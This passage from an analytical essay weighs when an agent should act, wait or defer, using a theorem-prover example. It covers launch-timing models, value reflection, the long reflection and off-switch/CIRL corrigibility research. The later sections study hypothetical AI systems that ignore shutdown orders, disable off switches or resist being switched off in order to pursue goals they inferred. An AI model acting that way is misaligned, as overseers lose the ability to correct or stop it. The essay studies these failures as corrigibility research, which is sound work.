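It may not have to choose between the two, however. Suppose the agent can carry out a tenth of the expansion now, at a cost of 10. That tenth will prove to be worth 15 or 7, and after one period the agent will know whether the rest is worth having. The small expansion gains 5 or loses 3, for an average gain of 1. If the news is good, the agent completes the expansion and gains another 45. The plan is worth

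**1 + 0.9 × ½ × 45 = 21.25**

which is more than twice as much as either expanding fully or waiting without learning. If the agent could also reverse the small step without loss, the plan would be worth 22.75. That is slightly better than the 22.5 from a pause in which the agent learns the answer without doing anything, because part of the expansion starts producing value a period earlier.

Small steps work only if they are informative. Building a tenth of a dam, for example, reveals little about how the whole dam would perform, because it holds no water. A step may also be harder to reverse than it looks. A program that expands to more machines may rewrite its own code to suit them, and removing the machines would not restore the old code. But where the steps are informative and easy to reverse, the argument from irreversibility favors gradual growth over hibernation.

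### When waiting is irreversible too

Waiting can also do damage that an agent cannot undo. For example, a power company that installs pollution filters cannot get its money back, which is a reason to wait for better evidence that the filters are needed. But if the pollution builds up and stays in the environment, the company cannot undo that either, which is a reason to install the filters now.

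Suppose that, in the example with values of 150 and 70, waiting one period would permanently reduce the value of the good outcome. If that value fell from 150 to less than about 122, the agent would do better to expand now, even though it would learn the outcome by waiting. A hibernating agent may be in this position if its machines decay or its skills become obsolete.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models when humanity should launch an AI far more capable than people. Both launching and waiting can do irreversible harm. A bad launch kills everyone, but while humanity waits, people whom the AI might have saved die of disease and old age. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist.

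In the basic version, people have an average of 40 years left to live, which corresponds to a yearly death rate of 1 in 40. A successful launch reduces the rate to 1 in 1,400, about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. The probability that a launch would be catastrophic starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it by the same percentage each year. A year of life counts equally whenever it comes, and a successful launch makes life longer but no better.

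If humanity had to launch immediately or never, these assumptions would favour launching as long as the risk of catastrophe was below about 97%. Since it can also wait, the best delay is

**t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]**

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, and s is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. The table shows the delays it recommends.

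| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | None | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are under ten years, and they tend to be short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the initial risk is 50% and research reduces it by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. In the same year 2.5% of people die, and half of them, or 1.25%, could have expected to survive the launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. If research instead reduces the risk by 90% a year, the risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so there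 is soon little to gain by waiting longer. The delays are longest in between, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take many years.

In this model, impatience can lengthen the best delay. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 20% a year, discounting future years of life by 3% raises the best delay from 7.3 years to 7.8. Most of the benefit of a successful launch comes centuries later, so an impatient decision-maker has less reason to hurry. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatience shortens the best delay, because waiting postpones the improvement.

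Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. Once a system capable enough to launch exists, researchers can test it instead of guessing what it will be like. He therefore assumes that safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower. In many scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years at that stage, and it can even be best to speed up earlier development to reach that stage sooner.

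In another version, humanity does not know how dangerous the system is. The risk at the start of the pause could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by a further 20%, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, humanity launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. Such tests can usually identify a very dangerous system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%.

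The same reasoning applies to the theorem prover. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier and simpler treatment of launch timing, points out that similar trade-offs arise well beyond AI launches. Suppose the prover starts with its 10% risk of failure and can reduce that risk by 20% a year by checking its own code. At the same discount rate and hazard as before, it should wait about two years before doubling. This estimate ignores whatever the prover produces in the meantime.

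The short delays Bostrom arrives at depend heavily on whose interests count. In the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he left out the perspective of minimising the risk to humanity's survival. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI development and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

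The best delay depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that only humanity's long-term survival counts, that other dangers threaten it with a probability of 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch would end those dangers. Each year of waiting then reduces the expected value by 0.1% instead of about 2.5%. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 20% a year, the best delay is about 21 years instead of 7.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is about 170 years, whereas in Bostrom's version it is best to launch at once.

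## Pausing to work out one's own values

People who accept every probability in Bostrom's launch model can still disagree about when to launch, because they disagree about whose interests count. No test of the AI will settle that disagreement. A decision-maker who is torn between such views needs time to think about what matters. Uncertainty about values can therefore be a reason to pause even for an agent that has nothing left to learn about the world.

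### Outcomes, values and changes of values

The theorem prover is uncertain about outcomes because it doesn't know whether doubling its machines would wreck it. A test could reduce that uncertainty. The prover is also uncertain about its values because it has only a rough idea of what makes a theorem important. Even if it had a complete list of the theorems it would prove after doubling, it would not know how good that result was. Thinking might help with that, but testing the hardware would not.

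An agent can expect its values to change without being uncertain about anything. The prover might know that with twice the machines it would come to prefer short proofs to useful ones. It could still object to the change, because its later self would work toward something the prover does not want now.

Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, put numbers on the first two conditions. A host is choosing between an outdoor and an indoor party, with a 40% chance of rain. Outdoors is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and indoors is worth 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain, so indoors has the higher expected utility, 0.61 to 0.60. If the right probability of rain could be anything from 30% to 50%, working it out before choosing would raise the host's expected utility by about 0.02. If the host is instead unsure how enjoyable an indoor party would be,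 and each indoor value could be up to 0.05 higher or lower, working out those values would add only about 0.004 (the paper prints 0.027, an arithmetical slip). In both cases, thinking is worth something only because it might lead the host to choose the outdoor party instead.

### Splitting an act into finer acts

London and Mohseni get a stronger result because reflection, in their model, gives the agent new options. At first the agent sees only a coarse act A, such as "spend ten years on important theorems". On reflection, it distinguishes two ways of doing A. It could work on theorems that many other results depend on, or on theorems that settle famous questions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values it will give these two versions after reflecting, and let q be the probability that it would do A in the first way if it did A without reflecting. The agent doesn't yet know these numbers, but it assigns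 probabilities to their possible values.

The theorem has two main conditions. The refinement reflection principle requires that

**U(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]**

where E stands for the expected value. The agent's present valuation of A must equal the valuation it expects to have, on average, after reflecting. Refinement uncertainty requires that the agent sees some chance that the two versions will differ in value.

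If A is currently the agent's best act and both conditions hold, free reflection raises its expected utility. To prove this, note that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater if the numbers differ and both weights are positive. Therefore

**E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂] = U(A)**

An agent that acts at once gets the average of the versions, while an agent that reflects can choose the best one.

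Suppose the prover values A at 10, and reflection splits it into two equally weighted versions worth 14 and 6. The average is still 10, but the prover can now choose the version worth 14. It gains 4, so reflecting is worthwhile if the prover loses less than 4 by doing it. The prover doesn't need to know beforehand which version is better. If it thought it had only a 50% chance of finding this difference, and that both versions would otherwise be worth 10, its expected gain would be 2.

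If the only drawback of thinking is the time it takes, the waiting formula gives the longest worthwhile delay. An option worth 14 later beats one worth 10 now as long as the multiplier is above about 0.71. At its usual discount rate and hazard, the prover could think for about 22 years before the delay outweighed the gain.

Good's theorem guarantees only that free evidence does no harm on average, whereas this theorem guarantees a gain because it assumes that the agent can choose between the versions. The prover can't choose to succeed, so it gains nothing by distinguishing "double and succeed", which is worth 20, from "double and fail", which is worth 0. The theorem applies when an agent reflects on the different things it could do. Reflection that only revises the values of outcomes the agent can't choose between, as at the party, is worth nothing unless it might change the decision.

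### When to stop thinking

Every further split that meets the conditions raises expected utility, so an agent that lost nothing by reflecting would never have a reason to stop. London and Mohseni therefore add a fixed loss of utility for each round of reflection. They assume that the expected gain shrinks with each round, towards zero. The agent should then continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as the fixed loss. If successive rounds have expected gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and the fixed loss is 1.5, the agent should reflect twice, for an expected net gain of 3.

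This rule can stop an agent too early if the gains do not shrink with each round. Suppose the first round gains 1 and makes possible a second round that gains 5, and each uses resources worth 2. Under the rule, the agent would not start, although the two rounds together would gain a net 2. Philosophy may often be like this, since someone may have to draw many useless distinctions before finding a useful one. An agent that expects this should compare whole series of rounds instead of judging each round alone.

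### Conflicting values and conflicting agents

Reflection can also help an agent that doesn't know how to weigh one value against another. For example, a doctor who cares about honesty and compassion may be torn between telling a patient bad news bluntly and withholding it. On reflection, the doctor might realise that breaking the news gently, with a relative present, is at least as honest as the blunt version and kinder than leaving the patient to guess. The doctor then doesn't need to decide how much kindness is worth how much honesty. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of finding an act that is better on every count, provided the agent hasn't ruled this out, but they don't show that the chance is large.

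In their example with two agents, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. At first it seems that whatever one gets, the other loses. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they wanted.

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. London and Mohseni start with a zero-sum game in which each player has two acts, then let one player reflect and split an act into two versions. If both players prefer the same version, they can drop the other, and their combined payoff may rise above zero. If they disagree, the combined payoff is still at least zero on average. The expected combined payoff is therefore positive, assuming the players settle on the stable outcome with the highest total. This does not show that the player who reflected gains. The proof also assumes that whatever makes a version better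 for one player does not tend to make it worse for the other. It does not apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the game zero-sum however finely the players describe their moves.

Both sides of a bargain can therefore expect to gain. Two parties in equal positions would split a resource in half. If they discover that it has two parts and that they value the parts differently, they can trade. The gain is largest when each party values only the part that the other does not, because both can then double their payoffs.

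### Whether to trust the conclusions

All these results rely on the reflection principle, under which an agent must expect its valuation to stay the same on average, even though it reflects in order to improve it. This is because its present valuation should already take account of what it expects to conclude. Suppose the prover values an act at 10 but expects to find that it consists of two equally weighted versions worth 9 and 5. If it trusts that future judgement, it should value the act at 7 now. Reflection lets it choose the version worth 9, which seems to be a loss of 1 from the original 10 but is a gain of 2 over the correct 7. Poh and Horvitz use an average of this kind, which they call the operative value, whenever there is no time to think further.

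The principle therefore makes sense only if the agent regards its later values as better informed than its present ones, which is the condition Skyrms set for beliefs. This condition may be harder to meet for values, because the agent must assign probabilities to the results of drawing distinctions it hasn't yet thought of. Poh and Horvitz imagine an analyst who asks a client to estimate the values the client would give after thorough reflection. A client could probably do this when planning a party, but it is much harder for a moral question that nobody has yet asked.

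The theorem's meaning also depends on whether reflection discovers the agent's values or replaces them. Suppose the prover now cares about useful theorems, but after years of reflection it cares about elegant ones and values the elegant version of its plan at 14. If it wanted elegance all along, it has gained 4. If reflection gave it a new goal, the elegant version may be worth only 6 by its original standard, in which case choosing it loses 4. The theorem's arithmetic is the same in both cases. London and Mohseni say they are modelling a more precise statement of commitments the agent already has, but they also say that inquiry can alter values themselves.

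Reflection may do neither. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), one commenter argues that people have settled values only for familiar situations and construct the rest as they go. Another points out that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they encounter ideas. After one course of reading, the prover might value its two versions at 14 and 6, and after another at 6 and 14. It would report a gain of 4 either way, even though neither answer was right. A program could at least check for this by giving copies of itself different reading, and then prefer acts that do well by all the copies' conclusions.

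An agent may also expect to reason badly when it reflects. If the prover has a probability ε of mistaking the version worth 6 for the one worth 14, reflecting is worth 14 − 8ε, which is more than the 10 it expects without reflecting if ε is less than a half. Ordinary mistakes do little harm here, because without reflection the prover would have had an even chance of the worse version anyway. The danger is greater if bad reasoning could lead it to an act it would never otherwise have considered. If it has a probability ε of becoming a fanatic and doing something worth −50, reflecting is worth 14(1 − ε) − 50ε, which is less than 10 if ε is more than 1/16.

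Dai thinks people are prone to errors of this kind because they are bad at philosophy, overestimate their competence at it, and are easily persuaded by plausible arguments. More time to think would not fix these flaws by itself. One commenter suggests not pursuing any set of values too single-mindedly, and starting with changes that almost everyone accepts. The prover could similarly decide in advance to let reflection change which theorems it works on, but not to do anything drastic as a result.

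### Moral uncertainty

Someone who knows all the relevant facts can still be unsure what is right, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. Suppose the prover could cool its new machines by draining a lake, which would kill the fish. It is 80% confident that the fish have no moral importance. Draining the lake is worth 10 if they don't matter and −20 if they do, so the expected utility of draining it now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the prover could settle the moral question first, it would drain the lake only if the fish didn't matter, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better as long as the multiplier is above a half. The calculation assumes that the prover can measure both moral views on the same scale, which may not be possible.

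In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues from history that such doubts should be widespread. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill thinks people today probably make equally serious mistakes, so they should keep their options open and try to learn more about morality.

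Not all moral uncertainty is a good reason to wait. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, divides it into narrower conditions. A person may be unsure what they would conclude after ideal reflection, and time to think can help with that. Their values may also be under-defined, in which case the question stays open however long they think. Others are unsure whether there are any moral facts to find. If the prover's values do not cover fish, it may have to make a decision about them instead of waiting to discover an answer.

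Keeping an option open is also useful only if whoever decides later will use it well. In another essay, which MichaelA quotes, Gloor objects to leaving hard moral questions to future generations for this reason. Careful people who are willing to change their minds would probably avoid most disasters anyway, so the greater danger is that such people will not be in charge. Likewise, the prover gains nothing by postponing its decision about the lake if its later self would drain the lake regardless of what it concluded.

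### Why this is not an argument for sleeping

London and Mohseni's theorem supports thinking before acting, but a hibernating agent does not think. Mathematicians might work out what makes a theorem important while the prover hibernated, but their conclusions would help the prover only to the extent that it shared their values.

Uncertainty about values doesn't always count against growth, either. The prover can know that more machines would help it prove theorems without knowing which theorems matter. But its uncertainty does give it reason to delay committing the machines to one kind of theorem, or destroying something it might later value, such as the lake. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) similarly argues that wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war are useful to a society whatever it eventually decides to aim for.

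A more capable mind might also reflect better. *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) argues that help from AI could make strategic research done today far less valuable, so researchers should concentrate on decisions that cannot wait for that help. The prover could have a similar reason to double before reflecting. Suppose doubling would halve the time the prover needs for reflection, but still carries a 10% risk of wrecking the prover. With the usual discount rate and hazard, and ignoring the other benefits of doubling, the time saved is worth the risk only if reflection would otherwise take more than about 14 years. This also assumes that doubling would not change the prover's values. If it did, the larger prover might reason well, but from values that the present one does not hold.

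### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have made the same argument for humanity as a whole. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposes the idea, quotes Ord's version at length in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). Humanity would first reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ended its prospects, and keep it low. It would then spend a long period, which Ord calls the long reflection, working out what it wanted before taking bold steps that it might be unable to reverse.

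In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in one of them he suggests a million years. He compares humanity to someone choosing a career. Since civilisation could last for billions of years, tens of thousands of years of thought would be like a few minutes in one person's life.

The delay itself would sacrifice very little of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that humanity loses about one part in five billion of that potential each year as distant galaxies move out of reach. At that rate, a 10,000-year pause would lose two millionths of the total, and a million-year pause would lose 0.02%. If a million years of reflection made the rest of the future even 1% better, the gain would be about fifty times the loss.

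The risk of catastrophe matters far more. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million. A 90% chance would require a yearly risk below about one in 95,000. The plan therefore starts with reducing the risk.

Hanson mainly objects that the pause would need a world government and might never end. Many small changes, each harmless, can add up within decades to a large change that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) adds that achieving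 security might itself require a world government, and forming one is the kind of decision that humanity was supposed to reflect on first.

In the discussion of Dai's post, Ord replies that he and MacAskill never proposed banning all new technology. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and humanity could take some of these during the reflection once it found them safe enough. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* similarly suggests allowing any change that is reversible in principle. Hanson answers that reversibility depends on how much cost and coordination people will accept, and that by a loose enough standard only extinction is irreversible.

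MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests a more practical way to begin, in which the country leading in AI pauses its most advanced development for a month and then decides whether it needs another month. If each pause showed that a longer one was worthwhile, a short delay could grow into a long reflection without anyone agreeing to thousands of years at the start. MacAskill also warns that a government could make its power permanent in much the same way, by using each period in office to secure a longer one.

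These replies answer the objection to freezing a whole society, because a ban on a few technologies needs less control and renewable pauses give people regular chances to end them. But the ban would still have to bind every country for as long as the reflection lasted, and people would be more used to the pause each time they decided whether to renew it. So Hanson's worry that it might never end remains. A single program that wanted to reflect would not need a world government, but it could also postpone its decision indefinitely.

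## Waiting for someone else's approval

An agent that is unsure of its aims can sometimes get help working them out. If the theorem prover's job is to prove whatever theorems its owner finds important, it could spend years reflecting on what makes a theorem important, or it could ask the owner, who might answer the same afternoon. Computer scientists have studied this kind of deferral mostly to find out whether an AI system would let people switch it off.

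### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It wants only what is best for the human, but the human alone knows U. The robot can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

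A rational human approves if U is at least 0 and refuses otherwise. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it is never worse than acting or stopping, whatever U turns out to be. Let G be the chance that U is positive times its average value in that case, and let L be the chance that U is negative times the average loss in that case. Acting at once is worth G − L, stopping is worth 0, and waiting is worth G. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two is therefore

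**Δ = min(G, L)**

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem, because the human's decision is evidence about U. A lightning strike that disabled the robot would not be evidence about U, so the robot has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the human.

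The proof assumes that the robot shares the human's goal, and that the human knows U and never makes a mistake. It also assumes that asking takes no time or effort, that there is only one decision to make, and that the robot has no other way to learn about U.

### Booking a hotel

Neth works through an example from *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

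Now suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the gain has fallen from 8 to 0.5, so a small inconvenience would outweigh it. At the theorem prover's discount rate and hazard, Rob should be willing to wait up to 39 years for Alice's answer in the first case, but only about ten months in the second.

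A designer could give Rob a stronger reason to ask by making it less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this also makes Rob less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from, because it becomes worse at picking one to propose.

### Agents that would rather not ask

As with Good's theorem, the argument can fail for agents that are averse to risk or ambiguity, or that doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth objects that Rob might be such an agent and might reasonably prefer not to hear from Alice. Designers could avoid building risk-averse agents, but many people are risk-averse and may want their assistants to be too.

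Neth notes that this objection depends on Rob deciding for itself after it hears Alice's answer. If her answer takes effect automatically, Rob has nothing left to decide, so its doubts about its own judgement do not matter. As long as Alice never makes a mistake, automatic deferral gives her the better of the hotel and no hotel in every possible case, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to refuse it. An agent that distrusts its own reasoning may therefore do well to bind itself to the answer in advance, if the answer is reliable.

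### When the answer may be wrong

Alice's answer may not be reliable. Rob could mishear her, or she could be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Suppose that, with probability ε, her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, and that Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel. In that case she approves with probability 1 − ε, and the booking is worth 45 on average. There is a 10% chance that she would dislike it. She then approves by mistake with probability ε, and the booking is worth −5 on average. Deferring is worth

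**0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε**

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob should ask only if 41ε is less than 0.5, which means the error rate ε must be below about 1.2%.

Deferring is worthwhile up to an error rate of Δ/(G + L). When Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60, this limit is 8/26, or about 31%, so Rob should defer even to a fairly unreliable adviser. The more confident an agent is, the more reliable its adviser must be for deferring to be worthwhile.

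Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring from learning. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, compared with 40 for booking at once. If Rob could instead listen to Alice and still make its own choice, it would book the hotel even if she said no. Her refusal would make it about 84% likely that she would dislike the hotel, but she would lose only 5 on average if she disliked it and gain 45 if she liked it, so booking would still be worth about 2.8. Listening is therefore worth 40, the same as not asking. Good's theorem guarantees that an agent like Rob loses nothing on average by listening to free advice, but this guarantee does not extend to obeying it.

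The error rate Rob should tolerate also depends on which mistakes Alice makes. In Neth's example, she is as likely to refuse a hotel she would love as one she would barely enjoy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If Alice's mistakes followed that pattern, Rob would do better by not asking only if she were wrong more than about 8% of the time.

For this kind of human, and for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

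**Δ = σ²r − |μ|c**

where r is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human's answers were as random as lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is confident about what it should do, so σ is small, and whether the toddler presses a big red button has little to do with how well the car is driving, so r is close to 0. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

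The case for asking gets stronger as the possible harm grows. If the 10% chance of a bad stay meant an average loss of 100 instead of 5, Rob should ask unless Alice is wrong more than about 20% of the time. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the related point that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that considers this evidence may prefer to stop, even if it wanted to continue before anyone objected. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

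Neth is less reassured. He borrows another of Russell's examples, in which an AI system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the system is confident enough that people would accept this, and thinks their answer might be misleading, it will go ahead without asking. Thorstad's argument works only if the system takes seriously the possibility that people would hate an orange sky. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. But if people's answers can mislead, designers must instead give the system roughly correct initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

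### A wrong model of what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what its owner wants, and does whatever it estimates is best. This robot does better than one that always obeys if the owner sometimes gives poor orders and the robot has the right model of the owner. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

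The results change if the model is wrong, but including irrelevant features is much safer than leaving out something the owner cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of what its owner cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, if the theorem prover's model of importance covered only length and elegance, and its owner cared about uses in medicine, the prover would treat many of the owner's requests as mistakes. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did well.

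Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to check its model. It obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation). For each one, it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A robot with an adequate model would nearly always have done as it was told. If the robot would often have done something else, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this check improved the results when the model was missing features and did no lasting harm when it wasn't.

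*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes errors that are harder to catch. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which would make the robot calculate 54 instead of −50.

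A robot with this error calculates that the risky route is worth at least 2. It takes that route whatever the human says and ignores an order to shut down on the way. Even if the human always gives the best possible orders, the average result is about −1. If separate code shut the robot down on command, regardless of its calculations, the human could achieve an average of 0.9.

Carey also shows how a faulty robot could pass Milli and colleagues' check. If the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict the human's orders perfectly and then do the bad one every time. Carey therefore recommends a shutdown module small enough for programmers to verify, which would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. However, a robot that expected the module to stop it might avoid situations in which the module could operate. *Core Safety Values for Provably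 Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes deference a separate goal that outranks the agent's other goals, so that deference does not depend on uncertainty.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game has only one decision, so the robot has no later chance to use what it learns. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds. (A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down.) The robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot now knows this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to ask about the other. It therefore ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next round.

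Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem. The human can then reject a proposal without ending the game, so the robot can infer from an order to shut down that nothing else it could do would be worthwhile either. People who want an agent to respect both instructions should therefore be able to ask it to pause without shutting it down.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised a more general problem, called fully updated deference. Suppose an agent thinks that one of two goals is right and that each is equally likely. Pursuing the right goal would achieve 10 and pursuing the wrong one 0, so acting on a guess is worth 5 on average. People know the right goal but could achieve only 6 by themselves. If these were the only options, the agent should let them switch it off and take over. But if it can stay on, learn the right goal by watching them, and then pursue that goal, it will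 achieve 10. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off even before it has learned anything.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their model, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the agent can get information and on how well its confidence matches its evidence.

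If the agent learns the right goal, people lose nothing when it stops deferring to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates what could happen if it learns the wrong one. An AI system wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that it doesn't know which colour that is. It asks them, they answer that it's red, and the system then has no reason to keep listening to them.

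In the post's exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell replies that this system ruled out from the start what people really want, which a well-designed system would never do. If it had ruled out people's exact preferences but allowed for something only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves. Russell also points out that staying on to observe is an action. People might object to it, for example because the system is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so an uncertain system should ask first.

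Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave it far from human values when it stops. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that the system might not wait for the evidence. It could predict where its learning would lead, act on that prediction, and ignore anyone who said the learning process was faulty.

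According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's reply works if the system's initial beliefs allow for what people really want. But people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong, and Carey's example of a sign error shows that a single mistake can remove the system's reason to obey. So uncertainty gives a sound agent a good reason to wait for approval, but people cannot rely on it to stop a faulty agent.

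The failures may often be mild. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, agents that disobey an order to shut down typically pause for more information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to take the action the human has just rejected. This result applies to agents that face repeated decisions, human error or a penalty for asking, but not to Carey's faulty robot, which continues along the risky route.

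### What the other person knows

So far, the human has known everything relevant about the proposed action. More often, each side knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that would delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

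| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval and cannot tell the user which code it has, the user should approve only on version 2.0, where running the code is worth 2 on average. This plan is worth 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the user should still approve only on version 2.0, and the plan is worth 1.75. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide correctly in all four cases, and waiting would be worth 2.

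Garber and colleagues prove that if either the human or the agent knows everything relevant that the other knows, the better-informed one can decide alone. An agent therefore gains nothing by waiting for the approval of someone who knows no more than it does. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information, or the agent less, can surprisingly make it best for the agent to defer less often.

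The theorem prover should therefore ask its owner which theorems matter before it commits its machines to one kind. It should include what it has found out, such as how long each kind would take, so that the owner can decide better. But if the owner has no idea whether the prover's code would work on twice the hardware, the prover gains nothing by asking. It should also ask only when the answer is worth more than the owner's trouble in giving it. As *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out, a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

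Waiting for approval is rarely a reason to hibernate. The owner's answer affects only some of the prover's decisions, so the prover can work on others while it waits. It would have a reason to sleep only if everything it could usefully do depended on the answer and the owner needed a long time to give it. Once the owner has answered, or can no longer tell the prover anything it doesn't already know, the prover has no reason to keep waiting.

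## Sleeping until conditions improve

An agent with nothing left to learn may still have a reason to wait, because the same resources may accomplish more later. This reason supports hibernation better than the other reasons do, since the agent need not be awake while conditions improve. The theorem prover, for example, could sleep for a century while people made computing cheaper.

### Waiting for a faster computer

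*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a lighthearted 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, considers a researcher who has one large calculation to run and enough money for one computer. It assumes that the computing speed a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. The researcher can buy a computer today, or do nothing for a while and then buy a faster one.

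Suppose the calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits s months before buying, the answer arrives after

**s + N × 2^(−s/18)**

months. Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the calculation, at first by N × (ln 2)/18 months. Waiting therefore helps only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

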